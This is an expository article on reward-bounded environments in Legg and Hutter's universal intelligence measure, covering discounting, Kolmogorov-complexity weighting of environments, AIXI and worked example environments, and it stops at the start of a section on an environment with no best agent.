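# Reward-bounded environments: the limit on total reward in reinforcement-learning definitions of general intelligence

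## Agents, environments and the problem of infinite reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that learn from reward. The system, or agent, acts on its environment and receives a response that includes a number grading how things are going. Theorists have also used this set-up to define intelligence. The best-known attempt, Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starts from the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into a single score. The score adds up the reward an agent would collect in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. To keep the sum finite, Legg and Hutter include only reward-bounded environments ("reward summable" in their wording), in which total reward can never exceed 1. The question is whether a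 score with this limit allows a meaningful comparison between agents.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and each exchange is called a cycle. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. In each cycle someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether they will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. A player who guesses right wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the coins as they land are the observation, and the winnings, either 1 dollar or 0, are the reward. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out.

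The history is the full record so far: first observation, first reward, first action, second observation, and so on. An agent (written π) is a rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment (μ) is a rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next pair of observation and reward. With fair coins, μ assigns probability 1/2 to a reward of 1 after the guess "one head" and 1/4 after either of the other guesses, so the best agent guesses one head every time. If the coins might be biased, a better agent would count the heads and adjust its guess. The definition allows this because π can depend on the whole history, not just the last cycle.

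Each reward is a rational number between 0 and 1, but this doesn't limit the total reward. Agents face no further restriction, so π could be a program, an uncomputable function or, in Legg and Hutter's example, a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Environments must be computable, meaning that a program can work out their probabilities. They can still be random, since a program can compute that a fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads even though it can't predict the toss.

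An agent also needs a goal, because without one its intelligence would never show in its actions. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one. They also considered explaining the goal in language, but this fails even for a cat or a dog. A reward signal avoids both problems. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Defining an environment therefore also defines a task, so a tester has nothing else to specify. People train animals in the same way, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the method shares a known weakness of animal tests, which is that the result mixes the ability to work out the task with the ability to do it.

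It may look odd that reward comes from the environment. In a shorter report a year earlier, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) granted that reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state, and that in humans this interpretation is built into the body, like the pain of touching something hot. They didn't let the agent control its own reward because it could then give itself the maximum forever. They thought the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they made that system part of the environment for simplicity.

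### Two agents tied at infinity

How well does a given agent do in a given environment? Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, spell out the calculation. Draw the first observation and reward from μ, then the first action from π given what has just arrived, then the next observation and reward from μ given the history, and carry on for n cycles. Add up the rewards. The average of that sum over all the histories chance could produce, each counted by its probability, is the expected reward over n cycles. The expected total reward, V, is the limit of this quantity as n grows:

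V = lim (n → ∞) E(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

If no reward is negative, the total over n cycles never falls as n increases. It therefore either converges to a finite number or grows without bound, which happens very easily.

Suppose an environment has a button that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle in which the agent presses it. Agent A presses it every cycle, and agent B presses it every tenth cycle. After 1,000 cycles A has 1,000 and B has 100, and the gap keeps growing. Yet V is infinite for both, so it cannot rank them. The coin game has the same problem. Always guessing one head earns an average of 50 cents a cycle and always guessing two heads earns 25, but over an endless game both totals are infinite.

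Reinforcement learning has three standard remedies. The first is to stop after a fixed number of cycles, n, and compare totals; for n = 1,000, A has 1,000 and B has 100. The second is to compare the average reward per cycle, which in the long run is 1 for A and 0.1 for B. The third is to discount, multiplying the reward of cycle k by a fixed weight such as 0.99^k, where the weights have a finite sum; A then gets 99 and B about 9.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still sorts tasks along these lines, with one more class for episodic tasks, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state.

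All three correctly rank A ahead, but they have other problems, which Hutter (2006) describes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. A fixed stopping point requires knowing the lifetime in advance, but in practice people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does. Letting the lifetime go to infinity also fails. Suppose an environment gives a reward only once, and the reward is (k−1)/k if the agent first claims it in cycle k. An agent with a lifetime of m cycles does best to wait until cycle m. As m goes to infinity, the best plan becomes to wait forever, which gives the agent no reward, even though it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

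Averages may also never converge. Hutter's example is a reward sequence with one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The average keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3. Hutter (2003) had kept the agent's lifetime finite in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* for a similar reason, because the total reward over an infinite lifetime might not exist.

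Discounting always gives a finite total when individual rewards are bounded, but someone has to choose the weights, and the choice can change which of two agents scores higher. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, object that the usual discount factor is arbitrary and has little meaning in engineering. They prefer tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, make the theoretical point that the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique optimal solution for tasks without a fixed end, so a discounting scheme has to be chosen. This is a bigger problem for a definition of intelligence than for engineering, because each choice of weights gives a different definition, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single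 one.

### Weighing environments by the length of their programs

The discussion so far has considered one environment at a time, but Legg and Hutter's score covers all computable environments. These can't all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would sum to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

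Their illustration comes from ordinary intelligence tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. Only 10 is marked correct, so the test rewards a preference for simple rules. An agent in an unknown environment faces the same problem on a larger scale, because many possible environments fit its history so far. Weighting environments by simplicity means that an agent that favours simple explanations will do well on average. A complex environment can still be easy, since an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex by this standard, though every agent succeeds in it.

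The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object and then halts. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its own length, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. In Alexander and Hutter's version, the K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that takes any suitably encoded history and returns the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

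Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the definition has to fix a reference machine, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) on which all the lengths are measured. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the standard argument that changing the language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. For example, any Java program becomes a Lisp program when preceded by a Java compiler written in Lisp, so an object's complexity in Lisp exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of that compiler, and the same holds the other way round. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for a single short object, and Grünwald and Vitányi say that a statement giving the exact complexity of one object is not very meaningful.

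K is also uncomputable. If a program could compute it, a short program could search for the first number whose complexity is at least m and print it. The short program would need a fixed part plus a description of m, which takes only about 2 log₂ m bits, so for large m it would be much shorter than m bits. But no program shorter than m bits can print a number whose complexity is at least m, so no program can compute K. A program can only approximate K from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs without knowing when it has found the shortest.

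Legg and Hutter weight each environment by 2^(-K), where K is its complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit program has a weight of 1/2,048. A difference in K between two reference machines therefore becomes a factor in the weight, and a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. In their 2006 report, Legg and Hutter accept that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and possibly significant for very simple ones.

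If every string of bits could be a program, the sum of these weights might well be infinite. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so each length contributes 2ⁿ × 2^(-n) = 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. The solution is to use a reference machine whose programs are prefix-free, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. A machine that reads its program one bit at a time and halts without waiting for an end marker has this property, because it reads no further bits once it has halted.

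For example, suppose the valid programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of them begins another, so a reader can split 110010 into 110, 0 and 10 without separators. The programs' weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. Adding 11 would raise the total to 1.25, but the code would no longer be prefix-free, because 110 and 111 both begin with 11.

In any prefix-free code, the sum of 2^(-l) over all programs, where l is the program's length, is at most 1. This follows from the probabilities of fair coin tosses recorded as 0s and 1s. The chance that the sequence begins with 0 is 1/2, the chance that it begins with 10 is 1/4, and the chance that it begins with a given program of length l is 2^(-l). Since no program begins another, no sequence can begin with two of them, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, which Hutter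 lists among the basic properties of K. Each environment contributes only its shortest program to the score, so the weights 2^(-K) of all computable environments also sum to at most 1.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has the same preference for short programs. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, initially gives simpler ones more credence, updates on its history and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI achieves the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, although no computer can run it exactly. Genewein and colleagues still use it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence.

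Finite weights do not break the tie between agents whose total reward is infinite. Suppose the button environment needs a program of 1,000 bits. Its weight is then 2^(-1000), and that weight times an infinite V is still infinite. A, B and every other agent that keeps pressing the button now and then would have an infinite score, however they did in other environments. Worse, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle no matter what the agent does. If the sum includes that environment, every agent has an infinite score, from AIXI to one that presses buttons at random.

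## Legg and Hutter's definition: a total reward of at most one

Legg and Hutter presented their solution to the problem of infinite totals in the 2006 report and repeated it with more examples in the 2007 paper. They start from discounting, which already gives finite totals, and work out which of its effects a definition of intelligence needs.

### The two effects of discounting

With geometric discounting, in which the weight of cycle k is γ^k for a fixed γ between 0 and 1, Legg and Hutter define the value of an agent in an environment as

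V(γ) = E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 adds about 0.42 to the weighted sum of rewards if it is 10 cycles away, and about 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away. Dividing this sum by the sum of the weights puts the value on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent that receives a reward of 1 in every cycle has a value of 1.

The weights make the sum finite and also set a time preference, which is a rate of exchange between reward now and reward later. Some time preference is unavoidable, because weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero.

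In an example from the 2006 report, which of two agents does better depends entirely on the time preference. An agent chooses 0 or 1, and its next reward equals its choice, so the best agent always chooses 1. Two weaker agents are compared. Agent C chooses at random in every cycle. Agent D chooses 0 for 100 cycles, then 1 until cycle 5,000, and then at random. After 100 rewards, C's expected total is 50 and D's is 0. The expected totals are equal after 200 rewards, and after 5,000 D's is 4,900 and C's is 2,500. From then on both earn reward at the same expected rate, so their long-run averages are equal.

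Discounting ranks C and D, but the order depends on γ. Counting from the first reward that an action can affect, C has a value of 0.5 whatever γ is. D has a value of 0.37 with γ = 0.99 and 0.90 with γ = 0.999. Legg and Hutter conclude that geometric discounting leaves the question of time preference open and only turns it into a parameter.

Legg and Hutter would have objected to geometric discounting even with an agreed value of γ, because it also fixes how far ahead an agent looks. They call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. When γ = 0.95, the horizon is 20 cycles. The first 20 cycles then carry about 64% of the total weight, and all those after the first 100 together carry less than 1%. A larger γ lengthens the horizon, but for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The horizon also stays the same over time,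 so an agent looks no further ahead in its ten-thousandth cycle than in its first.

Legg and Hutter were more attracted to quadratic weights, 1/k². These also have a finite sum, but they shrink much more slowly. The weights after cycle k add up to about 1/k, and those after cycle 2k to about half of that, so the next k cycles always carry about half of the remaining weight. An agent in cycle 100 therefore looks about 100 cycles ahead, and an agent in cycle 10,000 looks about 10,000 cycles ahead, so nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. Legg and Hutter also thought this resembled human planning, since people k years old don't usually plan much more than k years ahead.

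Hutter had already made this comparison with human planning in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, but he was uncomfortable with building even a growing horizon into the theory from the start. He preferred to weight cycle k by 2^(-K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so some distant cycles keep a noticeable weight, and the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. The quadratic weights also depend on a choice of exponent, because 1/k^1.5 has a finite sum too and gives more weight to the future.

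### A limit in place of the weights

Legg and Hutter's own solution has no weights. They require that the total reward from an environment can never exceed 1, whatever the agent does and however chance turns out. The value is then the plain expected total:

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The new rule excludes the button environment in which agent A (pressing in every cycle) and agent B (pressing in every tenth) both earned infinite total reward. But it allows a version in which pressing the button in cycle n gives a reward of 2^(-n). A's total is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, which is higher than B's total of 2^(-10) + 2^(-20) + … = 1/1,023.

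The limit does the first job of discounting, because no total can be infinite. The second job, setting a time preference, is now done by the environment, where early presses of this button are worth far more than late ones. Legg and Hutter describe the rewards as having the time preference already factored in, so the formula for V needs no parameter for it. There are infinitely many such environments with different schedules of reward, and the score sums over all of them.

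Hutter had come close to this idea in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He noted that if the reward in cycle k could be anything from 0 to 2^(-K(k)), an environment could produce the effect of a more short-sighted discount by giving smaller rewards. This still limits the reward in each cycle separately, whereas Legg and Hutter limit only the total, so an environment can give its entire reward of 1 in cycle 1,000,000.

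Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this limit has a drawback, because it restricts the environments as well as the individual rewards. They answer the objection that the real universe has no such limit by saying that the limit belongs to the system that assigns the rewards. They add that geometric or harmonic discounting inside the environment is a simple way to meet it. In a short abstract from the same period, *A Formal Definition of Intelligence for Artificial Systems*, they justify the limit only by the need for a finite V. They say that the resulting set of environments appears to be the largest useful one, but they don't prove it.

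### The formula and its bounds

With V under control, the definition fits on one line. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Here E is the set of all computable reward-bounded environments, K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ on the chosen reference machine, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in μ. These terms correspond closely to the informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". V represents the ability to achieve, and E represents the wide range of environments. Goals have no separate symbol because each environment defines its own goal through its rewards. Only the factor 2^(-K(μ)), which gives simpler environments more weight, has no counterpart in the informal definition.

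The 2006 report also expresses the score as the agent's value in a single environment that mixes all the others. It is as if a machine drew environment μ with probability 2^(-K(μ)) and connected the agent to it without telling the agent which one it was. If the probabilities sum to less than 1, the machine may draw nothing, and the agent then gets no reward. Υ is the expected total reward from one draw. To score high, an agent must therefore work out from its history what kind of environment it is in while there is still reward to collect.

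The score always lies between 0 and 1, and the proof takes three steps:

1. No reward is negative, and the rewards in any history sum to at most 1. The total in every history therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so does its average over histories. Hence 0 ≤ V(π, μ) ≤ 1 for every agent and every environment in E.
2. Multiplying by the weight gives 0 ≤ 2^(-K(μ)) · V(π, μ) ≤ 2^(-K(μ)). Each environment contributes at most its own weight.
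3. By Kraft's inequality the weights sum to at most 1. As one adds environments to the score, it therefore never falls and never passes 1, so it converges to a number between 0 and 1.

Every agent scores below 1, because E includes an environment that never gives any reward, and no agent can earn that environment's weight. Every agent also scores above 0, because E includes an environment that gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle, whatever the agent does, and nothing afterwards.

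The second step also limits how much any one environment can affect an agent's score. Two agents' total rewards in the same environment differ by at most 1, so an environment with a 100-bit program can change the gap between their scores by at most 2^(-100). Most of the score comes from environments with short programs.

### Two environments with numbers

The 2007 paper describes two small environments that satisfy the limit. The order of events matters when calculating their total rewards. The reward r_k arrives before the agent chooses its action a_k, so it can depend on actions up to a_(k−1) but not on a_k.

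The first environment rewards alternation. The agent has two actions, up and down, and the observation is always empty. The reward in cycle k is 2^(-k) if the agent's last two actions differed and 0 otherwise. The agent has not taken two actions before cycle 3, so the rewards in cycles 1 and 2 are assumed to be 0 and the first possible reward is 2^(-3). An agent that always alternates receives 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4. For a uniformly random agent, each action differs from the one before with probability 1/2, so its expected total is half as much, 1/8. An agent that always chooses up receives 0.

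The second environment is a playground slide. The agent starts at the bottom, where it can rest or climb. Resting earns a small reward, 2^(-k-4) in cycle k. Climbing earns 0, but the agent then slides down whichever action it takes next, and sliding earns 2^(-k) in cycle k. An agent that considers only the next reward will always rest.

Here the first reward that depends on an action comes in cycle 2. An agent that always rests collects 2^(-6) + 2^(-7) + 2^(-8) + … = 1/32. An agent that climbs whenever it is at the bottom gets nothing in even-numbered cycles but collects 2^(-3) in cycle 3, 2^(-5) in cycle 5 and so on, for a total of 1/6, more than five times as much.

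For a random agent, call the expected total x. Half the time it rests, receives 2^(-6), and is back at the bottom one cycle later, where all future rewards are half as large. The other half of the time it climbs, receives 0 and then 2^(-3), and is back at the bottom two cycles later, where future rewards are a quarter as large. So

x = ½(1/64 + x/2) + ½(1/8 + x/4),

which gives x = 9/80, or about 0.11.

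The same method works for agents that make the better or worse choice most of the time. Legg and Hutter's learning agents choose at random in 10% of cycles, and half of those random choices match the agent's usual choice, so at the bottom of the slide such an agent makes its usual choice 95% of the time.

| Environment | Agent's behaviour | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | Always alternates | 0.250 |
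| Alternating | Random | 0.125 |
| Alternating | Always repeats one action | 0 |
| Slide | Always climbs | 0.167 |
| Slide | Climbs 95% of the time | 0.162 |
| Slide | Random | 0.113 |
| Slide | Rests 95% of the time | 0.041 |
| Slide | Always rests | 0.031 |

A random agent does much better on the slide than a short-sighted one because it climbs half the time, but the effect on Υ is tiny. If the slide needed a 50-bit program, climbing 95% of the time instead of resting 95% of the time would change Υ by about 10^(-16).

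### From random agents to AIXI

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, so Legg and Hutter rank their example agents by informal argument. They put a random agent at the bottom among agents that are not trying to do badly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that the lowest score belongs to a variant of AIXI that minimises expected reward, and that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high.

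Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. It has a high V in chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter place it below a very simple learning agent, which they call "basic". That agent records which rewards followed each pair of observation and action. In 90% of cycles it takes the action with the highest estimated next reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments, including very simple ones.

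Legg and Hutter then improve the basic agent in two steps. They first base its statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards. This lets it discover that alternating actions earns reward, which the basic agent cannot do because it doesn't relate an action to the previous one. They then have the agent choose actions by the sum of the next two estimated rewards. It now finds that climbing the slide is worth a cycle without reward, so once it has learned the rewards it belongs in the table's 95% climbing row rather than the 95% resting row. Legg and Hutter expect each of these agents to score higher than the one before. They make no firm prediction for humans. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

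Legg and Hutter's ranking is plausible, but they don't prove it. They say that the basic agent beats the random one in almost all environments, yet the two tie wherever actions make no difference to reward, and the random agent wins on the slide. The ranking depends on the total weight of the environments on each side, which they don't estimate. They favor a longer memory because an agent with more history can adapt to every regularity that the basic agent can. But that agent also has many more combinations to learn about, so it may learn more slowly and lose reward in environments where it needed only the last observation. Legg and Hutter say that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which one scores higher.

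Legg and Hutter rank AIXI highest and write its score as the maximum of Υ over all agents. Υ is an agent's expected total reward in the mixture of environments, and AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward in that same mixture. No other agent can therefore do better, provided that some agent attains the maximum and that AIXI and the score use the same reference machine. AIXI's first place follows from how its inventor and his co-author built the measure, so it is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

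Legg and Hutter also cite, in support of the score, Hutter's theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can do so. The theorem supports the score less than it seems to, because in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* Hutter defines convergence by the average reward per cycle. In a reward-bounded environment, the average over m cycles is at most 1/m, so it goes to 0 for every agent, and even a random agent converges to the optimum in this sense. A better reason to take a high score seriously is that simple environments have most of the weight, so an agent can score very high only by doing well in most of them.

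### How the score grew out of an order relation

Before Legg and Hutter introduced the score, Hutter had defined an "intelligence order relation" under which AIXI is at least as intelligent as every other agent. One agent is at least as intelligent as another under this relation if its expected reward is at least as high in every cycle and after every possible history. Hutter took the expectation over all environments consistent with that history, giving more weight to shorter programs, and counted rewards from the current cycle k up to a horizon m_k. An earlier account of the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, also adds up rewards only to a horizon, and calls them "credit".

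This relation is so demanding that it cannot rank some pairs of agents. If one agent does better after a history that begins with a red light and another does better after one that begins with a green light, neither is at least as intelligent as the other. Hutter himself asked how useful the relation would be for agents of intermediate intelligence. It also depends on the horizon, its only free parameter.

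Υ removes both difficulties. It is calculated only from the expected total reward from the start of the interaction, so every agent gets a single number and any two agents can be compared. Because total reward is limited, rewards can be summed over an endless interaction, and the definition needs no horizon. However, Υ lacks the guarantee in Hutter's relation, since an agent with a higher score may still do worse than a lower-scoring one after many particular histories.

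Legg and Hutter presented the informal definition and a first sketch of the measure in a 2005 conference poster, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*. The April 2006 report gave the full argument about discounting. They submitted the long version to a journal that September, and it appeared online in November 2007.

The framework is still in use, though not always with the limit. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use the score as a scale for placing artificial general intelligence, at roughly the level of a median human, and superintelligence, which outperforms large groups of human experts. They say they do not use the score literally, and they set no thresholds on it. They still describe it as expected cumulative reward, but their account of AIXI's optimality assumes a chosen time horizon or discounting scheme instead of a limit on the total. Legg and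 Hutter's limit had removed the need for that choice in 2006.

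## Which environments the limit rules out and which it lets in

A limit of 1 on total reward excludes many familiar games in their usual form, including the coin-guessing game Legg and Hutter use to introduce their framework.

### Seven test cases

The Two Coins Game pays 1 for every correct guess, so over an endless game every agent's expected total is infinite. A player exceeds the limit of 1 with the second correct guess, so the game is outside E, the set of environments that count towards Υ.

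A single game of chess satisfies the limit. The environment makes the opponent's moves, gives a reward of 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and then gives 0 forever. It has to keep sending empty observations after the game because an interaction never ends in this framework. Chess repeated forever, with a reward of 1 for each win, breaks the limit unless the opponent is unbeatable, because the limit has to hold for every agent, including agents that nobody could build. If the opponent is a deterministic program that starts each game afresh, an agent can repeat one winning sequence of moves in every game.

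Shrinking rewards don't always keep the total within the limit. If the reward in cycle k is 1/k, the total is 1.5 after two cycles, about 7.5 after 1,000 and 14.4 after a million, and it has no upper bound. Legg and Hutter recommend "harmonic" discounting as one way to meet the limit, but their 2006 report makes clear that they mean weights of 1/k².

Rewards of 1/(k(k+1)), which are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, qualify because they are rational and sum to 1. Rewards of 6/(π²k²), where π is the number 3.14… and not an agent, shrink at about the same rate. They also sum to 1, since the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, or about 1.64. But they are irrational, and the definition allows only rational rewards.

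The last test case is a series of lotteries. In cycle k, the environment holds an independent draw that pays 1 with probability 2^(-k). The expected total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, but there is about a 25% chance that the total is 2 or more.

| Environment | Highest expected total | Largest possible total | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Coins Game, 1 per correct guess | infinite | unlimited | No |
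| One chess game, 1 for a win | at most 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Chess for ever, 1 per win, beatable opponent | infinite | unlimited | No |
| Reward of 1/k in cycle k | infinite | unlimited | No |
| Reward of 6/(π²k²) in cycle k | 1 | 1 | Yes, but the rewards are irrational |
| Reward of 1/(k(k+1)) in cycle k | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Reward of 1 with probability 2^(-k) in cycle k | 1 | unlimited | Only on average |

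### Making an excluded game fit

There are several ways to bring an excluded game within the limit, and they change the task in different ways.

One way to bring an environment within the limit is to shrink its rewards. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes a chimpanzee that sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana whenever it presses the matching button. With a reward of 1 per banana, the game breaks the limit. In a second version, played by a robot, a correct press earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. An agent that always matches the ball collects a total of 1. A robot that always presses the first button has an expected total of 1/3, so the two agents' rewards are in the same ratio as in the original game. The score need not affect what the subject receives, so an ape can still get a whole banana for each correct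 press.

But half of the total now depends on the first press and seven-eighths on the first three. An agent that presses at random ten times, then works out the rule and never makes another mistake, has an expected total of 0.334, hardly more than the robot that never learns. If press n is worth 1/(n(n+1)) instead, the same agent's expected total is 0.394.

Another way to meet the limit is to stop giving reward once the total reaches 1. The Two Coins Game then rewards only the first correct guess. Every guess has at least a 1/4 chance of being right, so the chance of n wrong guesses in a row is at most (3/4)^n, which goes to 0 as n grows. With probability 1, then, every agent eventually guesses correctly, and since V does not penalise delay, every agent has an expected total of 1. The same is true if each of the first 100 correct guesses earns 1/100.

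The same thing happens in endless chess. A player who picks legal moves at random has a tiny chance of beating a weak, unchanging opponent in any one game, so in an endless series it is certain to win eventually. If only the first win earns reward, this player gets the same total as a grandmaster. The cut-off version can distinguish between agents only in environments where some of them might never succeed.

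A third way is to end the game after a fixed number of guesses. If the Two Coins Game lasts for 100 guesses and each correct guess earns a reward of 1/100, the best agent earns 1/2 on average and an agent that always guesses two heads earns 1/4. Every guess counts equally, so an agent facing biased coins has time to learn the bias. The drawback is that the game must have a fixed length. Υ doesn't require anyone to choose that length, because E contains a version of the game for every length, but versions whose lengths take more bits to describe get less weight.

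A counter that withholds any reward that would take the total above 1 guarantees that an environment stays within the limit. This is useful in practice because no general procedure can inspect an environment's program and decide whether its rewards stay within the limit. For any program, we can build an environment that gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle and another 1 in a later cycle k if the program halts after exactly k steps. This environment exceeds the limit exactly when the program halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether a program halts for all programs.

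### A limit on every history or on the average

As the lotteries in the table show, the limit can apply to the total reward or only to its expected value. Legg and Hutter require that the total never exceed 1, and they infer that the expected total is also at most 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe present the limit as Legg and Hutter's, but they define an environment as reward-bounded if the expected total, V, is at most 1 for every agent. Insa Cabrera repeats their definition in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011). *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also limits only the expected total, and it allows negative rewards.

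The per-history limit implies the expected-value limit, because an average of numbers that are at most 1 is itself at most 1. In a deterministic environment, which responds to the same actions in the same way every time, the converse also holds:

1. Suppose that some history has a total above 1. Rewards are never negative, so the total must already exceed 1 after some finite number of cycles, n.
2. Take the agent that performs the n actions from that history in order, whatever it observes.
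3. Because the environment is deterministic, this agent is certain to produce the same n cycles. Its expected total is therefore above 1, which breaks the expected-value limit too.

The third step fails when the environment is random, because repeating the same actions may not produce the same rewards. Suppose that, with probability 1/1,000, an environment gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 1,000 cycles and nothing afterwards, and that otherwise it never gives any reward. Every agent's expected total is 1, but the actual total can be 1,000. The expected-value limit allows totals this large, but if V is at most 1, the chance of a total of 1,000 or more is at most 1 in 1,000.

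The benefit of the stricter version can be hard to see. Suppose an environment tosses a fair coin in each cycle, gives a reward of 1 the first time the coin lands heads, and gives no reward afterwards. The chance of a reward in cycle k is 2^(-k), as in the separate lotteries, and the expected total is again 1. Every agent has the same V in both, but the per-history limit admits this environment and excludes the lotteries.

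The proof that Υ lies between 0 and 1 uses only the expected totals, so it works with either version of the limit. The per-history limit is easier to enforce, because a counter can do it during a single run, whereas checking the expected-value limit requires considering all possible runs and all possible agents. The expected-value limit lets in more environments, so the two versions define different scores.

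### How many rewards an environment can pay

In their 2006 report, Legg and Hutter allow each environment only a finite set of possible rewards, so that an agent can't receive unlimited information in one cycle. Although they don't mention it, this restriction and the per-history limit together mean that such an environment can give only finitely many nonzero rewards.

Let δ be the smallest nonzero reward in the set of possible rewards. After n nonzero rewards, the total is at least nδ. The total can't exceed 1, so n is at most 1/δ. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, an agent can be rewarded at most once.

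The report's example of a set of perceptions shows how restrictive the limit is. It pairs "cold" and "roasting" with a reward of 0, "hot" with 0.3 and "warm" with 1. In a reward-bounded environment with these perceptions, an agent can be hot at most three times. Once it has been warm, it can only be cold or roasting from then on. Such an environment can still reward the right action after a million cycles, but it can't give an endless stream of small rewards.

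The 2007 paper no longer says that the set of rewards is finite. Its two worked examples, the alternation task and the playground slide, give rewards such as 2^(-k), which take infinitely many values. But Legg and Hutter still say that perceptions come from a finite set, and every perception includes a reward, so strictly speaking the paper's definition excludes these examples. The simplest correction is to keep the set of observations finite and let a reward be any rational number from 0 to 1.

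A condition that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add also requires shrinking rewards. They object that the limit admits an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 ever after, which they call "quite useless". If the first reward doesn't depend on the action, this environment adds the same amount to every agent's Υ and can't affect a comparison. They therefore require that, from any point, two courses of action at most n steps long lead to different sums of reward, so that an agent's actions always matter.

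At least one of those two courses includes a nonzero reward. An agent could take that course, then do the same from its new position, collecting nonzero rewards forever. In a deterministic environment with finitely many reward values, this would violate the limit. The condition and the limit are compatible only if the rewards can become arbitrarily small, as they do in the robot's version of the ball game.

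Lotteries can keep the set of rewards finite. The environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 2^(-k) instead of a reward of 2^(-k). The alternation task then needs only the rewards 0 and 1, and an agent that always alternates still has an expected total reward of 1/4. With a separate draw in each cycle, the task meets the expected-value limit, and there is always some chance of another reward. To meet the per-history limit as well, the environment can draw one winning cycle in advance, choosing cycle k with probability 2^(-k), and give a reward of 1 in that cycle only if the agent has just alternated. The total reward is then at most 1, and its expected value is still 1/4.

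This equality holds for agents that follow a fixed plan, but agents that learn from reward do worse in the version with one winning cycle. In the original task, an agent whose first two actions differ receives 1/8 in cycle 3 and can infer that alternating brings reward. In the version with one winning cycle, an agent that always alternates has a 75% chance of never receiving a reward, and if it does receive one, no further reward is available. The environment could signal success through its observations, but the agent would first have to learn what the signal meant.

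### An environment with no best agent

Some environments meet the per-history limit and still cause problems. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a version of the waiting problem that Hutter raised in 2006. The agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle. It receives only one reward, 1 − 1/t, where t is the cycle in which it first chooses 1.

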